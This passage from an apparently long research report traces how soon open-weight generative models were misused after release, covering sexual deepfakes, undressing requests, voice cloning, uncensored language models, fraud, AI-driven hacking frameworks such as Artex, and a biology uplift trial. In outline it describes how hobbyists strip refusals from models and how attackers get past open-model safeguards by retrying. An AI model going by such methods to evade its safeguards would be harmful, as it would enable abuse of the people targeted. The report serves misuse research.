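They compared each family's share of NSFW search results with its share of ordinary ones. If a family accounts for 40% of the NSFW results and 16% of the ordinary ones, the ratio is about 2.5, and people use it disproportionately for NSFW content. The table gives the NSFW share, then the ordinary share, for five of the ten families.

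| Model family | Search results on Reddit | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40% and 16% | 62% and 41% | 94% and 91% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 46% and 24% | 8% and 9% | No data |
| HunyuanVideo | 6% and 9% | 16% and 24% | 5% and 3% |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% and 11% | 6% and 3% | 1% and 6% |
| Mochi 1 | 0.2% and 4% | 0.7% and 14% | No data |

Kamachee and colleagues name the first four families as disproportionately used for NSFW content. Only Wan 2.x fits that description on all three measures. HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video each fit it on only one. Much of Wan's lead comes from its general popularity, because it accounted for nearly the same share of the ordinary videos on Civitai as of the NSFW ones.

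Mochi 1 may be an exception to the 2022 pattern. It made up 14% of the ordinary video models on Civitai and the archive but less than 1% of the NSFW ones. If those figures are right, an open-weight video model can be popular with hobbyists without becoming popular for pornography.

The search terms make such findings less certain. The researchers searched for "mochi", which is also a rice cake, and "Cosmos", which is both another model family and a likely subject for AI art. Unrelated results would inflate the share of ordinary content and make a model's use look less sexual than it was. This may have happened with Cosmos, whose ratio was 0.01 on Reddit but 0.83 among Civitai's models. Mochi 1's ratio was more consistent, at 0.05 in both places, but its name could have skewed both figures.

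Using NSFW content as a stand-in for NCII is a larger problem. Kamachee and colleagues did this because people hide NCII and searching for it raises legal and ethical problems. They acknowledge that some NSFW videos are cartoons, but saw no sign that any of the ten model families was used disproportionately to make them.

That still leaves realistic videos of invented people. Making NCII requires a model that keeps a real person's face recognisable from frame to frame, whereas people making pornography of invented performers may care more about movement. The two groups could prefer different models, and the counts would not show it. The counts also cover only late 2025, so they can't show whether NSFW use began before or after other uses.

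For comparison, the researchers counted Reddit results for Grok Imagine, xAI's video generator. Its weights are private, but xAI deliberately allows NSFW videos. Grok Imagine accounted for 12.7% of the NSFW results, with a ratio of 0.58. The paper gives Wan's ratio on Reddit as 1.39 in this comparison and 2.54 in its main results. Wan's results were more disproportionately NSFW than Grok Imagine's by either figure, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

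Shortly after the researchers collected these data in November 2025, people began using Grok's image editor to make sexual pictures of real people. It produced up to 7,751 sexualised images in an hour. There was no sign of this in a count of NSFW videos from November, partly because the abuse involved a different feature.

### Image editing and private people

An image-editing model changes a photograph according to a written instruction. Many are available on Hugging Face as Spaces, small applications that anyone can run in a browser without downloading the weights. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tested them in three ways for the research organisation AI Forensics.

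The researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 generative tasks, up to 100 per task, on 25 June 2026. They then used a language model to look for safeguards in the source code of the Spaces that produced pictures or video. Only 3% of these contained any check on the output, and none checked the user's request or photograph.

A Space without a filter could still be safe if the model inside it refused. The researchers therefore identified nine models behind the leading image-editing Spaces and tested each one. They gave each model a picture of an AI-generated person and asked it once to undress the person, without trying to trick it, and seven of the nine complied.

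To find out what people actually wanted, the researchers then published image-editing Spaces of their own and recorded the requests for a week. Users received an error message instead of a picture. The Spaces didn't advertise sexual content, but 73% of the 1,081 distinct requests were sexual. Of those sexual requests:

- 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of the people targeted were women.
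- 6.7% targeted a minor, which amounts to about 53 requests in one week.

Recognisable people appeared in only 3.6% of all requests. The rest involved people who looked like members of the public, although the researchers couldn't tell how many were real rather than AI-generated. In the first weeks of Stable Diffusion, by contrast, celebrities were the main targets. As with nudify services, users need only one photograph of a person to target them.

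The 1,081 requests may come from far fewer people. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or addresses. Users who got an error message had a reason to try again, and removing duplicates doesn't catch a reworded request.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound because the Spaces they studied were not labelled NSFW. The share is plausibly higher on Spaces that openly offer nudity, but it could be lower for image editing in general. People refused by other services have more reason to look for an unfamiliar Space than people who want to remove a background, who have plenty of other tools.

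The experiment is the best available evidence of what people try to do with these editors, but it can't show what they did first, because it covered a single week and the researchers knew of no earlier collection of real requests on Hugging Face to compare it with. AI Forensics published the findings on 28 July. Two days later, in a letter from the Joint Economic Committee (2026), a US senator asked Hugging Face how it reviewed image-editing Spaces before making them public.

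### Singers before sexual misuse of voices

By August 2023, people were sharing cloned voices in much the same way as image adapters. *Real-time Detection of AI-Generated Speech for DeepFake Voice Conversion* (2023), a study of how to recognise such voices, describes finding examples on Hugging Face with a Discord community's search tool. The eight voices belonged to three American presidents, two other public figures, a singer and two actors.

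These were voice-conversion models, which turn one person's speech into another's voice and can work fast enough to use during a call. The researchers chose the eight for variety, so we can't tell from the list which kinds of people were most popular. But it does show that strangers could download a model of a particular famous person's voice, much as they could download a deepfake model from Civitai.

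*Not My Voice!* (2024), a catalogue of harms from speech generators, includes the case of a Singaporean singer whose voice someone cloned against her will, citing press coverage from 30 May 2023. In another case, a musician publicly rejected a track that used a clone of his voice. The catalogue also lists a scam aimed at grandparents, so fraud was an early use of cloned voices too.

Hobbyists give away cloned celebrity voices, but the main complaint about commercial voice cloning is that companies sell voices that can replace the people they came from. *Not My Voice!* lists the cases of an Irish voice artist who found an AI version of her voice on sale and Latin American actors who lost work to foreign cloning companies.

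Some actors say they never agreed to be cloned. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026) describes a lawsuit against the company Lovo by two American actors, who allege that it misled them into providing samples for a limited project and then sold synthetic versions of their voices. A Scottish actor alleges that a rail company used a clone of her voice for train announcements without proper consent. These cases resemble the early complaints of illustrators, but the threat to income is more direct because the clone does the job the actor was paid to do.

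Sexual misuse appears later in this literature. In *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*, a July 2025 study of risks to voice actors, one participant describes AI-generated pornography in modified video games that used the voices of actors' characters. The actors learned about it from fans. The first record of a cloned singer is about 26 months older than this one.

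The true gap may be much smaller. The account doesn't say when people made the pornography, and actors who learn of it only from fans will usually report it late. The researchers were studying voice professionals, who are likely to talk about contracts and pay. Nobody has searched early voice-sharing communities for sexual recordings the way several teams searched Civitai.

In the dated record, voice cloning is thus a counterexample to the claim that sexual misuse always comes first. It fits the other half of the 2022 pattern, in which people began copying artists at least as early as they began making sexual images. The time from release to misuse can't be calculated because the catalogue doesn't identify the program used to clone the singer's voice.

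### Sexual role-play after the LLaMA leak

Meta released the language model LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023. The full model leaked online within days, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office. Stable Diffusion had also leaked while access was limited to researchers.

Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) wrote to Meta on 6 June that they feared people would use LLaMA for spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 578*, dated 26 June, instead concerns sexual role-play by chatbots built on LLaMA, including scenes of rape and abuse. The entry relies on a Washington Post story. Futurism also summarised the story and noted that people had already used other AI models for sexual purposes.

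The database's date is about four months after LLaMA's release, but the practice could have begun much earlier. The founder of a role-play site told Fortune that the commercial chatbot service Character.AI had shown how popular such characters could be, and that LLaMA's release then created "a gold-rush-type of scenario". This is one businessman's recollection, but it suggests that demand existed before LLaMA's weights spread.

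Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) provide better dates in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. They searched Hugging Face for "uncensored" language models, meaning models without effective safeguards. Starting from 1,218 known examples, they used links between models and training datasets to identify 11,598. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The growth therefore began one to two months after LLaMA's release.

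Some of the models are older than LLaMA, so LLaMA gave this community a better base model but did not start it. The first 36 are dated 2 March 2022, when Hugging Face began to store creation dates, so they may be older. They include GPT-J, a general-purpose model that criminals later advertised as the basis of a hacking chatbot.

About three quarters of the 11,598 models counted as "uncensored" are compressed copies, which hobbyists make so that a model will run on an ordinary computer. The definition also covers general base models that never had safeguards. The most downloaded "uncensored" model, with nearly 20 million downloads, is the original version of Mistral 7B, a base model that people use for many ordinary purposes.

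Other models start out with safeguards, which hobbyists then remove. Some fine-tune the models on examples without refusals, and others suppress the internal activity that produces refusals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Producers published about 89 originals a month until a program released in late 2025 automated the work, and about 338 a month after that. The easier versions of DreamBooth had a similar effect on images.

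### Role-play or hacking?

Sexual role-play was one of the most common purposes that uploaders gave for these models. Lin and colleagues found it in the descriptions of 3,446 models, compared with 413 for offensive cybersecurity. The largest group, 5,056 models, offered uncensored content in general. A model could belong to more than one group.

Uploaders' labels don't match the kinds of harmful request that the models answer most often. In a test of 84 uncensored models, the models answered 89% of requests about malware but 40% of requests for adult content. If technical ability alone determined which misuse came first, malware should have been at least as prominent as role-play.

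Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that ran uncensored models, of which 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. But two of the seven directories they searched list only NSFW chatbots, so the sample favoured role-play.

The two studies had different results on GitHub. Lin and colleagues found 229 applications, including 14 for sexual role-play or storytelling and none they classed as hacking tools. 10a Labs found 1,643, including 92 for sexual role-play or storytelling and 257 for cybersecurity. 10a Labs searched for types of application as well as model names, and used a language model to classify the results without checking its accuracy. GitHub also attracts people who write software, while someone who wants a sexual conversation can load a model into an existing chat program without leaving a trace on GitHub.

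A cybersecurity tool may be legitimate, since companies also pay people to attack their systems. 10a Labs judged 25% of the applications explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous. Neither study shows which use began first, because both count what had accumulated by the time of the search. The evidence that role-play came early is news coverage from June 2023.

### Who is harmed by sexual role-play?

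A private conversation with an invented adult character has no obvious victim, however unpleasant the scene. The AI Incident Database's entry on LLaMA lists only the general public as the harmed party. Role-play is a poor match for the sexual images of 2022, even though both count as NSFW, because those images showed real people who hadn't consented and so necessarily affected someone besides the user.

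Sexual role-play about children is more serious. Fortune found that text-based child sexual abuse scenarios were the most popular kind on the role-play site whose founder it interviewed. Lin and colleagues describe a service with more than 14,000 active users that had hosted similar prompts. The service tried to ban them, but users found ways around the bans. Text about an invented child doesn't record the abuse of a real one, but some countries prohibit it. It may also encourage people who already have a sexual interest in children, though none of these sources measures whether it does.

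Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, told Fortune that it would be hard to hold anyone liable for fantasies people act out on a computer at home. A chatbot made to imitate a former partner would be closer to a deepfake, and could be used to harass that person if its owner shared the conversations. The available counts do not separate such chatbots from those that play fictional characters.

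Removing a model's refusals does not by itself harm anyone. The same modified model can help a novelist write a violent scene, a security tester examine a network, or a criminal write malware.

### Releases and first recorded misuse

The gaps below run from a model's release to the first dated record of its misuse. Misuse may have begun before anyone recorded it, so the true gap could be shorter than the one listed, but not longer unless the model leaked before its release. The gap is one day for Wan and four months for LLaMA, which doesn't show that people misused Wan sooner, because there may have been no one recording what people did with LLaMA in March 2023.

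| Model and release | First recorded misuse | Gap | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, 22 August 2022 | Sexual images of celebrities, by 17 August with leaked weights; imitation of artists in the week of release | None | Good for Reddit's bans on 24 August, weaker for the leak |
| LLaMA, February 2023 | Sexual role-play, 26 June 2023 | About four months | Weak: one news story, and the practice was older |
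| Open voice-cloning models, no single release date | Imitation of a singer, 30 May 2023, by an unidentified program; sexual misuse on record by July 2025 | Unknown | Weak: few cases, and little searching for sexual misuse |
| HunyuanVideo, 3 December 2024 | NCII community using it, by 26 February 2025 | At most 12 weeks | Moderate: one community, already familiar with the model |
| Wan 2.1, 25 February 2025 | Pornographic clips and modified models, 26 February 2025 | About one day | Good for NSFW content, weak for NCII |
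| Image-editing models, several releases | Requests to undress people, summer 2026 | Unknown | Good for what users requested, none for timing |

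## Which feared harms came later or stayed rare?

Three years before Stable Diffusion, OpenAI worried that publishing a language model would help people spread propaganda. Later warnings added fraud, hacking and biological weapons. Fraud appeared early. Political fakes appeared too, but researchers who counted them in 2024 found far fewer than the warnings had implied. Hacking with open-weight models became common only in autumn 2026, and the evidence on biological weapons still comes from experiments.

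A feared harm can be missing from the early record for three reasons:

- It came late. It became common long after people had the means to cause it.
- It is rare. Researchers looked where it should show up and found few cases.
- It is hard to see. It may be common, but victims and observers can seldom recognise it.

### What OpenAI feared from GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released those versions in May, August and November, and watched for misuse between releases.

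OpenAI's researchers monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Some members discussed misusing GPT-2, apparently because it was in the news, but they showed little technical understanding, and the talk had died down by May. By November the researchers had seen a few explicit plans for misuse but no direct misuse in public forums.

Poor writing doesn't explain this. Researchers at Cornell University picked the best samples of fake news written by GPT-2 and showed them to people. Readers found stories from the second-smallest version credible about 66% of the time. They found those from the two largest versions credible around 75% of the time, similar to real New York Times articles.

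A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing, and the resulting models produced text consistent with each ideology. An existing detector caught much less of the fine-tuned output. The experiment showed that extremists could make such models, but it is not evidence that any did.

Misuse by amateurs was rare in 2019, but misuse by governments was hard to detect, a gap in the monitoring that Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge. Unlike amateurs, state-backed groups don't plan in public forums, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

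Solaiman and colleagues also predicted that the danger would grow once someone built an interface that unskilled people could use, as had already happened with face-swapping, though they couldn't say when. That prediction held up better than the fear of fake news.

People worried about deception again when image models came out in 2022, and Google withheld DreamBooth's code for that reason. In 2023 two US senators wrote to Meta that they also feared LLaMA would be used for fraud and malware, but the model's first recorded misuse was sexual role-play.

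### Political fakes in 2023 and 2024

Press reports seem to show that political deception was common. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) collected 191 cases from January 2023 to March 2024. The most frequent goal was influencing public opinion (27%), followed by making money (21%), fraud (18%) and harassment (6%). Typical political cases included campaign pictures of invented urban decay and fake recordings of politicians.

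The percentages are shares of 249 tactic labels. The researchers labelled each tactic in a case separately, so a campaign that combined fake accounts with forged news articles counts twice.

The bigger problem is that press reports are biased. Reporters cover a fake recording of a party leader, but they rarely cover a sexual image of a private woman on an anonymous board. Non-consensual intimate imagery received only 22 of the 249 labels, in a period when Civitai alone hosted more than 13,000 models of real people. News stories and models are different units, but the contrast is large enough to show that press counts are a poor guide to which misuse was more common.

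Elections provide a better test because many people were looking for fakes. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world and said AI was amplifying it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every use of AI in WIRED magazine's database of that year's elections around the world.

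The study found no intention to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed messages for a voice clone to read aloud, and Venezuelan journalists used AI newsreaders to avoid government retribution. Of the other 39 cases, four were financial scams that used politicians' faces and 35 were attempts at political deception, in a year of elections worldwide.

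Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making each deceptive item without AI, for example by hiring an actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. Crude edits, such as slowing down a politician's speech, were also much more common than AI fakes. The ratio was 7 to 1 in one collection of falsehoods about the American election and more than 20 to 1 in Bangladesh.

The best-known AI fake of 2024 was a phone call that imitated President Biden's voice and told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact reports that the call took 20 minutes and $1 to make, and that it stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The lack of similar calls suggests that cost was not the main obstacle to making them.

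Convincing political deepfakes seem to have been rare in 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan consider whether the compilers of a list of 78 deepfakes missed most cases, and point to a separate list, begun in September 2023, which has only 133 entries. A fake video also needs a large audience to influence an election, and somebody is likely to report a video that many people see.

Machine-written propaganda is harder to assess because readers have no reason to suspect that a language model wrote a fake account's ordinary-looking comments. Marchal and colleagues also warn that the press probably under-reports covert operations. A short list of deepfakes therefore doesn't show that such accounts were rare too.

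### Has political deception grown since 2024?

Realistic video has become much easier to make since the 2024 elections, so the findings from that year may be out of date. Kapoor and Narayanan expected better technology to change little, because people who already agree with a false story will accept crude evidence for it.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025), a more recent paper, offers some support. It finds that influencers, political consultants and other creators tend to make their AI use obvious, or use AI to promote somebody, because this lowers the legal and reputational risk. A cartoon of a candidate as a hero can be effective propaganda even if everyone knows AI made it. The paper also describes hostile uses that don't depend on deceptive pictures, so a count of deepfakes would miss part of what propagandists do with AI.

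This evidence is about what creators choose to do and why, and it doesn't measure how many fakes circulated in any election of 2025 or 2026. The claim that political deception stayed rare is well supported only up to the end of 2024, and such deception may have become more common since then.

Community fine-tuning seems to have mattered little for political fakes. An image model can usually depict well-known politicians without an adapter, as Stable Diffusion could with film stars. Marchal and colleagues have a category for repurposing an existing model, often an open one, in ways its developer didn't intend. They gave it two of their 249 labels, and one of those was for research. But reporters seldom learn which model produced a fake picture, so they could easily miss the use of an adapter.

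### Fraud came early

Scams and fraud account for 45 of the labels in Marchal and colleagues' data, and 22 of these involve impersonating a real person. Criminals used fake celebrities to promote worthless investments and imitated relatives or managers, sometimes with a cloned voice. One finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call in which several of his colleagues were faked. Fraud was well established by early 2024, so it belongs with the early harms.

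The true amount of AI-assisted fraud is hard to measure, because someone who receives a fraudulent email can't tell whether a person or a language model wrote it, let alone which model. Victims of a fake video call are more likely to discover the method, and their cases are more dramatic, so the record probably overrepresents fake calls relative to ordinary emails.

Criminals didn't need a specialised model for most of this. Marchal and colleagues find that reported misuse relied mainly on easily accessible features that took little technical skill to use. A fraudulent email to a company's accounts department can look the same as an honest one, so a commercial chatbot has little basis for refusing to write it.

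By July 2023, sellers were advertising a chatbot for criminals called WormGPT. They said it ran on GPT-J, an open-weight language model from 2021. If that was true, WormGPT is an early example of criminals selling an adapted open-weight model.

There is little sign that criminals achieved much with WormGPT. Marchal and colleagues cite a report that it could write effective phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, but this doesn't show that a customer used it to rob anyone. GPT-J was also much weaker than the commercial chatbots of 2023, so WormGPT's main attraction was probably that it didn't refuse harmful requests.

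Only three of the 249 labels concern cyberattacks. Criminal chatbots that could be used for hacking were on sale within months of LLaMA's release, but the steady volume of attacks that people feared came much later.

### Hacking rises in autumn 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

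On 3 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was still warning of a future "unprecedented rise" in incidents. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) also reports that experts had not seen criminals exploit more flaws, even though developers were finding many more.

Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The rise had thus begun in the same month that Martin reported none. Officials were watching for it but took up to 12 weeks to announce it.

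The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a language model plan and carry out an attack with little supervision. Developers had built them for organisations to test their own defences. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC found attackers combining these tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell illicit access to companies' closed models.

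The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that ordinary security measures could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The tools made attackers faster, more persistent and cheaper to employ. They also left many traces, which makes these attacks easier to detect than AI-written email, though the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier.

One framework, Artex, attracted most of the attention. According to an FBI alert of 13 November, described by Greig (2026) in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, Artex works with any large language model and lets people with minimal technical skill attack many targets at once. Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

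The FBI says malicious use of Artex had begun by August 2026. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints the bureau's alert, which mentions thefts from South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Such a report is much stronger evidence of harm than an advertisement for a criminal chatbot.

The size of the overall rise is less certain. A second FBI warning, on 5 December, gave no number of incidents (ThreatRoundup, *FBI*, 2026). Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*, reports that some security firms had more work than they could handle and blamed AI, but others disagreed. Publicity about Artex could also have led more victims to recognise and report such attacks.

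AI-assisted hacking predates 2026. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, writes that the incidents resembled earlier ones. The volume rose late, about three and a half years after LLaMA's release, probably because models first had to become good enough at long technical tasks.

### Attackers shared software more than models

Many attackers seem to have managed without fine-tuning. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, said in November 2026 that his firm was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly left decisions to AI agents. He said that even older open models such as DeepSeek's were effective with a good framework, and that their safeguards were "easy to overcome"; an attacker who met a refusal could start again.

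Johnson describes one of Loui's examples, an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target, asked the model to find a way in, and gave it hardly any further guidance. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

Some groups may still have preferred the "uncensored" language models on Hugging Face, where researchers have counted thousands of them. The NCSC's phrase "open models" covers both these and the developers' originals, so we can't tell from it what share of attackers used each. But the resellers' customers were using closed models, and Loui's account suggests that unmodified open models were good enough for many other attackers.

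Community sharing also mattered because people copied and adapted the attack software, much as hobbyists do with image models. The developer of Artex removed it from GitHub in October after reports of abuse, and denied responsibility for other people's crimes. By then, copies, modified versions and a commercial edition were circulating. For *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, Cox (2026) spoke to several people who were still distributing Artex in late November.

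Researchers had found 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the open internet by 24 November, according to ThreatRoundup, and 90% of them first appeared after the developer removed the original. The count includes some panels that belonged to researchers and legitimate testers and omits any that their owners had hidden, so it doesn't measure the number of attackers. It does show that removing the original didn't stop Artex from spreading, just as users re-uploaded image models after Civitai deleted them.

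Artex also fits the forecast OpenAI's researchers made in 2019. The language models already existed, and attacks by less skilled people increased after someone packaged the models in a convenient tool. Nudify websites had done the same for sexual images years earlier.

### A laboratory test of biological misuse

In biology, the main fear is that a language model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea in a real laboratory between June and August 2025.

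The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless laboratory virus. Participants received safety training but no scientific instruction.

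Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three tasks at the core of the process, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and so few people succeeded that the trial couldn't rule out a large effect. The results are compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. The tasks proved much harder, and the researchers calculate that this left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

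Other results suggest a modest benefit. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. The difference was just short of statistical significance overall, but was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The group with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

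Novices gained much more in a computer-based test. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

The two results can both be right, because answering a question about an experiment is different from doing the experiment. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more useful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. The models also often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

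### Why the trial doesn't settle the matter

Models have improved much since the trial ended in August 2025. Better models could correct the mistakes with sequences and materials that held participants back, and Hong and colleagues point out that newer tools built for biology already make fewer of them. People are also learning to use AI more effectively. In the trial, 40% of participants with language models never uploaded a picture for analysis. The researchers caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

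The trial also included only novices, each working alone. A trained biologist might gain more from the same model, because they could ask better questions and notice wrong answers. They might gain less if its answers contained only what they already knew.

In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, and they worked on separate tasks, some of them simplified. Someone acting in secret would have to obtain the equipment and materials and join the stages into one process. Completing the tasks therefore wouldn't prove that a person could make a dangerous virus.

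The trial can't show whether community fine-tuning matters for biology, because participants used closed services. With the safety classifiers off, they were in a somewhat similar position to someone using an equally capable open-weight model without refusals. The press cases that Marchal and colleagues collected don't show this either, because none of their categories concerns biological weapons.

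No biological attack carried out with the help of a generative model is publicly known. A successful attack would be hard to miss, even if investigators never learned that a model had contributed, so the absence of known attacks is fairly good evidence that successful ones are at most very rare. It is much weaker evidence that attempts are rare, because a person who failed in a private laboratory might leave no public trace. Calling this harm "late" would assume that it will happen, which neither the trial nor the absence of known attacks can establish.

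## Why does sexual misuse of real people arrive so early?

Sexual deepfakes probably spread sooner than propaganda or fraud because their makers face fewer obstacles. One person can make them from public photographs, and they don't need to fool anybody. Earlier experience probably doesn't explain the difference. People had been making sexual deepfakes for almost five years when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, so many were ready to use it, but so were propagandists and fraudsters, whose trades are far older.

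### Face-swapping before 2022

The word "deepfake" comes from the username of a Reddit member who opened a forum on 2 November 2017. Its members used machine-learning software to put the faces of female celebrities onto performers in pornographic videos. Reddit removed the forum on 7 February 2018. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) found 20 other forums and websites where people made deepfakes. The 13 that disclosed their membership had almost 96,000 members in total, although one person could belong to several.

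Ajder and colleagues at Deeptrace, a company that detects deepfakes, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, nearly twice as many as seven months earlier, and 96% were pornographic. IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* reports that this share had not changed over those months. Ajder told the magazine that the team had found no pornographic deepfakes of men.

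The count probably missed a larger share of the non-pornographic videos than of the pornographic ones. Dedicated pornographic sites held 13,254 of the videos, whereas a face-swapped joke or political clip could be anywhere on the internet. But even if the search had found only one in ten of the non-pornographic videos, pornography would still make up about 69% of the total.

The tools of the time limited who could take part, because most needed around 250 pictures of the target and many required programming skills and a powerful graphics processor. The app for undressing women that appeared in June 2019 needed only one photograph. It had 95,464 active users that month, most of them probably in the day after a journalist criticised it, and the traffic overwhelmed its servers. Its makers withdrew it, then sold it for $30,000, and copies kept circulating. Demand for an easy tool was therefore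 large three years before Stable Diffusion.

### Six conditions that shorten the path to harm

A new model can lead to harm quickly when most of the following are true:

- One person can complete the act alone. A fraudster needs a victim who pays, and a propagandist needs people to spread the fake. Someone making a sexual deepfake at home needs nobody's cooperation.
- The raw material is public. In 2019 a target needed hundreds of pictures online, which mostly meant celebrities. A LoRA needs about 20, and an image editor needs one.
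- Imperfect output is good enough. Ajder told Fortune (2019) that most deepfake videos could not yet fool most people. Even so, the four largest deepfake pornography sites had more than 134 million views.
- Nobody has to be deceived. Many viewers know that the pictures are fake, and forums label them as such. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) notes that such an image makes no claim that the person did what it shows, which is an obstacle to regulating it under American law. The person depicted can be harmed either way.
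- The reward is immediate. Perpetrators interviewed for research cited in the same paper mentioned curiosity and experimentation, and some called what they did a joke. A finished picture satisfies any of these motives at once.
- One person's work serves many others. The "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai had about 430 downloads each on average, and every download can produce an unlimited number of images.

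The table shows how well five kinds of misuse meet these conditions, with "yes" counting as one point and "partly" as half a point. The scores are this report's own analysis and do not come from any of the studies.

| Condition | Sexual deepfakes | Style imitation | Political deception | Fraud | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person can do it alone | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
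| The raw material is public | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Imperfect output is good enough | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Nobody has to be deceived | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| The reward is immediate | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| One person's adapter serves many | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Total out of 6 | 6 | 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Some of these scores are debatable. Style imitation scores six for copying an artist, but taking the artist's income is harder because a client has to accept the copy. Biological weapons get "partly" because an attacker doesn't need to deceive the victims but may have to deceive suppliers. Fraud gets "partly" for imperfect output because a scammer who sends thousands of messages needs to fool only a few people.

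### Where the scores fit the dates, and where they don't

Sexual deepfakes and style imitation tie for the highest score, and people were doing both within days of Stable Diffusion's release in August 2022. The first evidence that an artist was short of money came a year later, which fits the distinction between copying an artist's style and taking their paid work. Biological weapons rank last, and no biological attack using a generative model is publicly known.

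This agreement is weak evidence, because it was easy to choose conditions that matched the dates once they were known. The cases that don't fit are more informative.

Fraud appeared earlier than its score would predict. Ajder and colleagues mention reports from 2019 of criminals using synthetic voices against businesses. Fraud and political deepfakes both score 2.5, but by early 2024 scams that impersonated real people were well established, while convincing political deepfakes were still rare. The conditions don't account for the size of the reward or how well organised the people seeking it already are. Criminals run fraud as a business, so they can tolerate many failed attempts and have a reason to try every new tool.

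Voice cloning doesn't fit this explanation well either. A sexual recording in an actor's voice meets the same six conditions as an imitation of a singer, so the two should have appeared at about the same time. The first known examples are about 26 months apart, but few people were looking for the sexual recordings.

The open video model Mochi 1 is a third exception. It was popular with hobbyists but apparently little used for pornography, even though anyone could have made sexual deepfakes using only the model and public photographs. Perhaps it was bad at the task, or people already had a model they preferred. The six conditions can make harm arrive sooner only if the model is good enough at the task, which is also why AI-assisted hacking took so long to become common.

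### Sexual content in the training data

Stable Diffusion could produce nudity when it was released because its developers trained it on web images that included pornography. Kamachee and colleagues consider this a main reason people used it for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Hobbyists made little sexual use of the next version, which Stability AI trained on filtered data.

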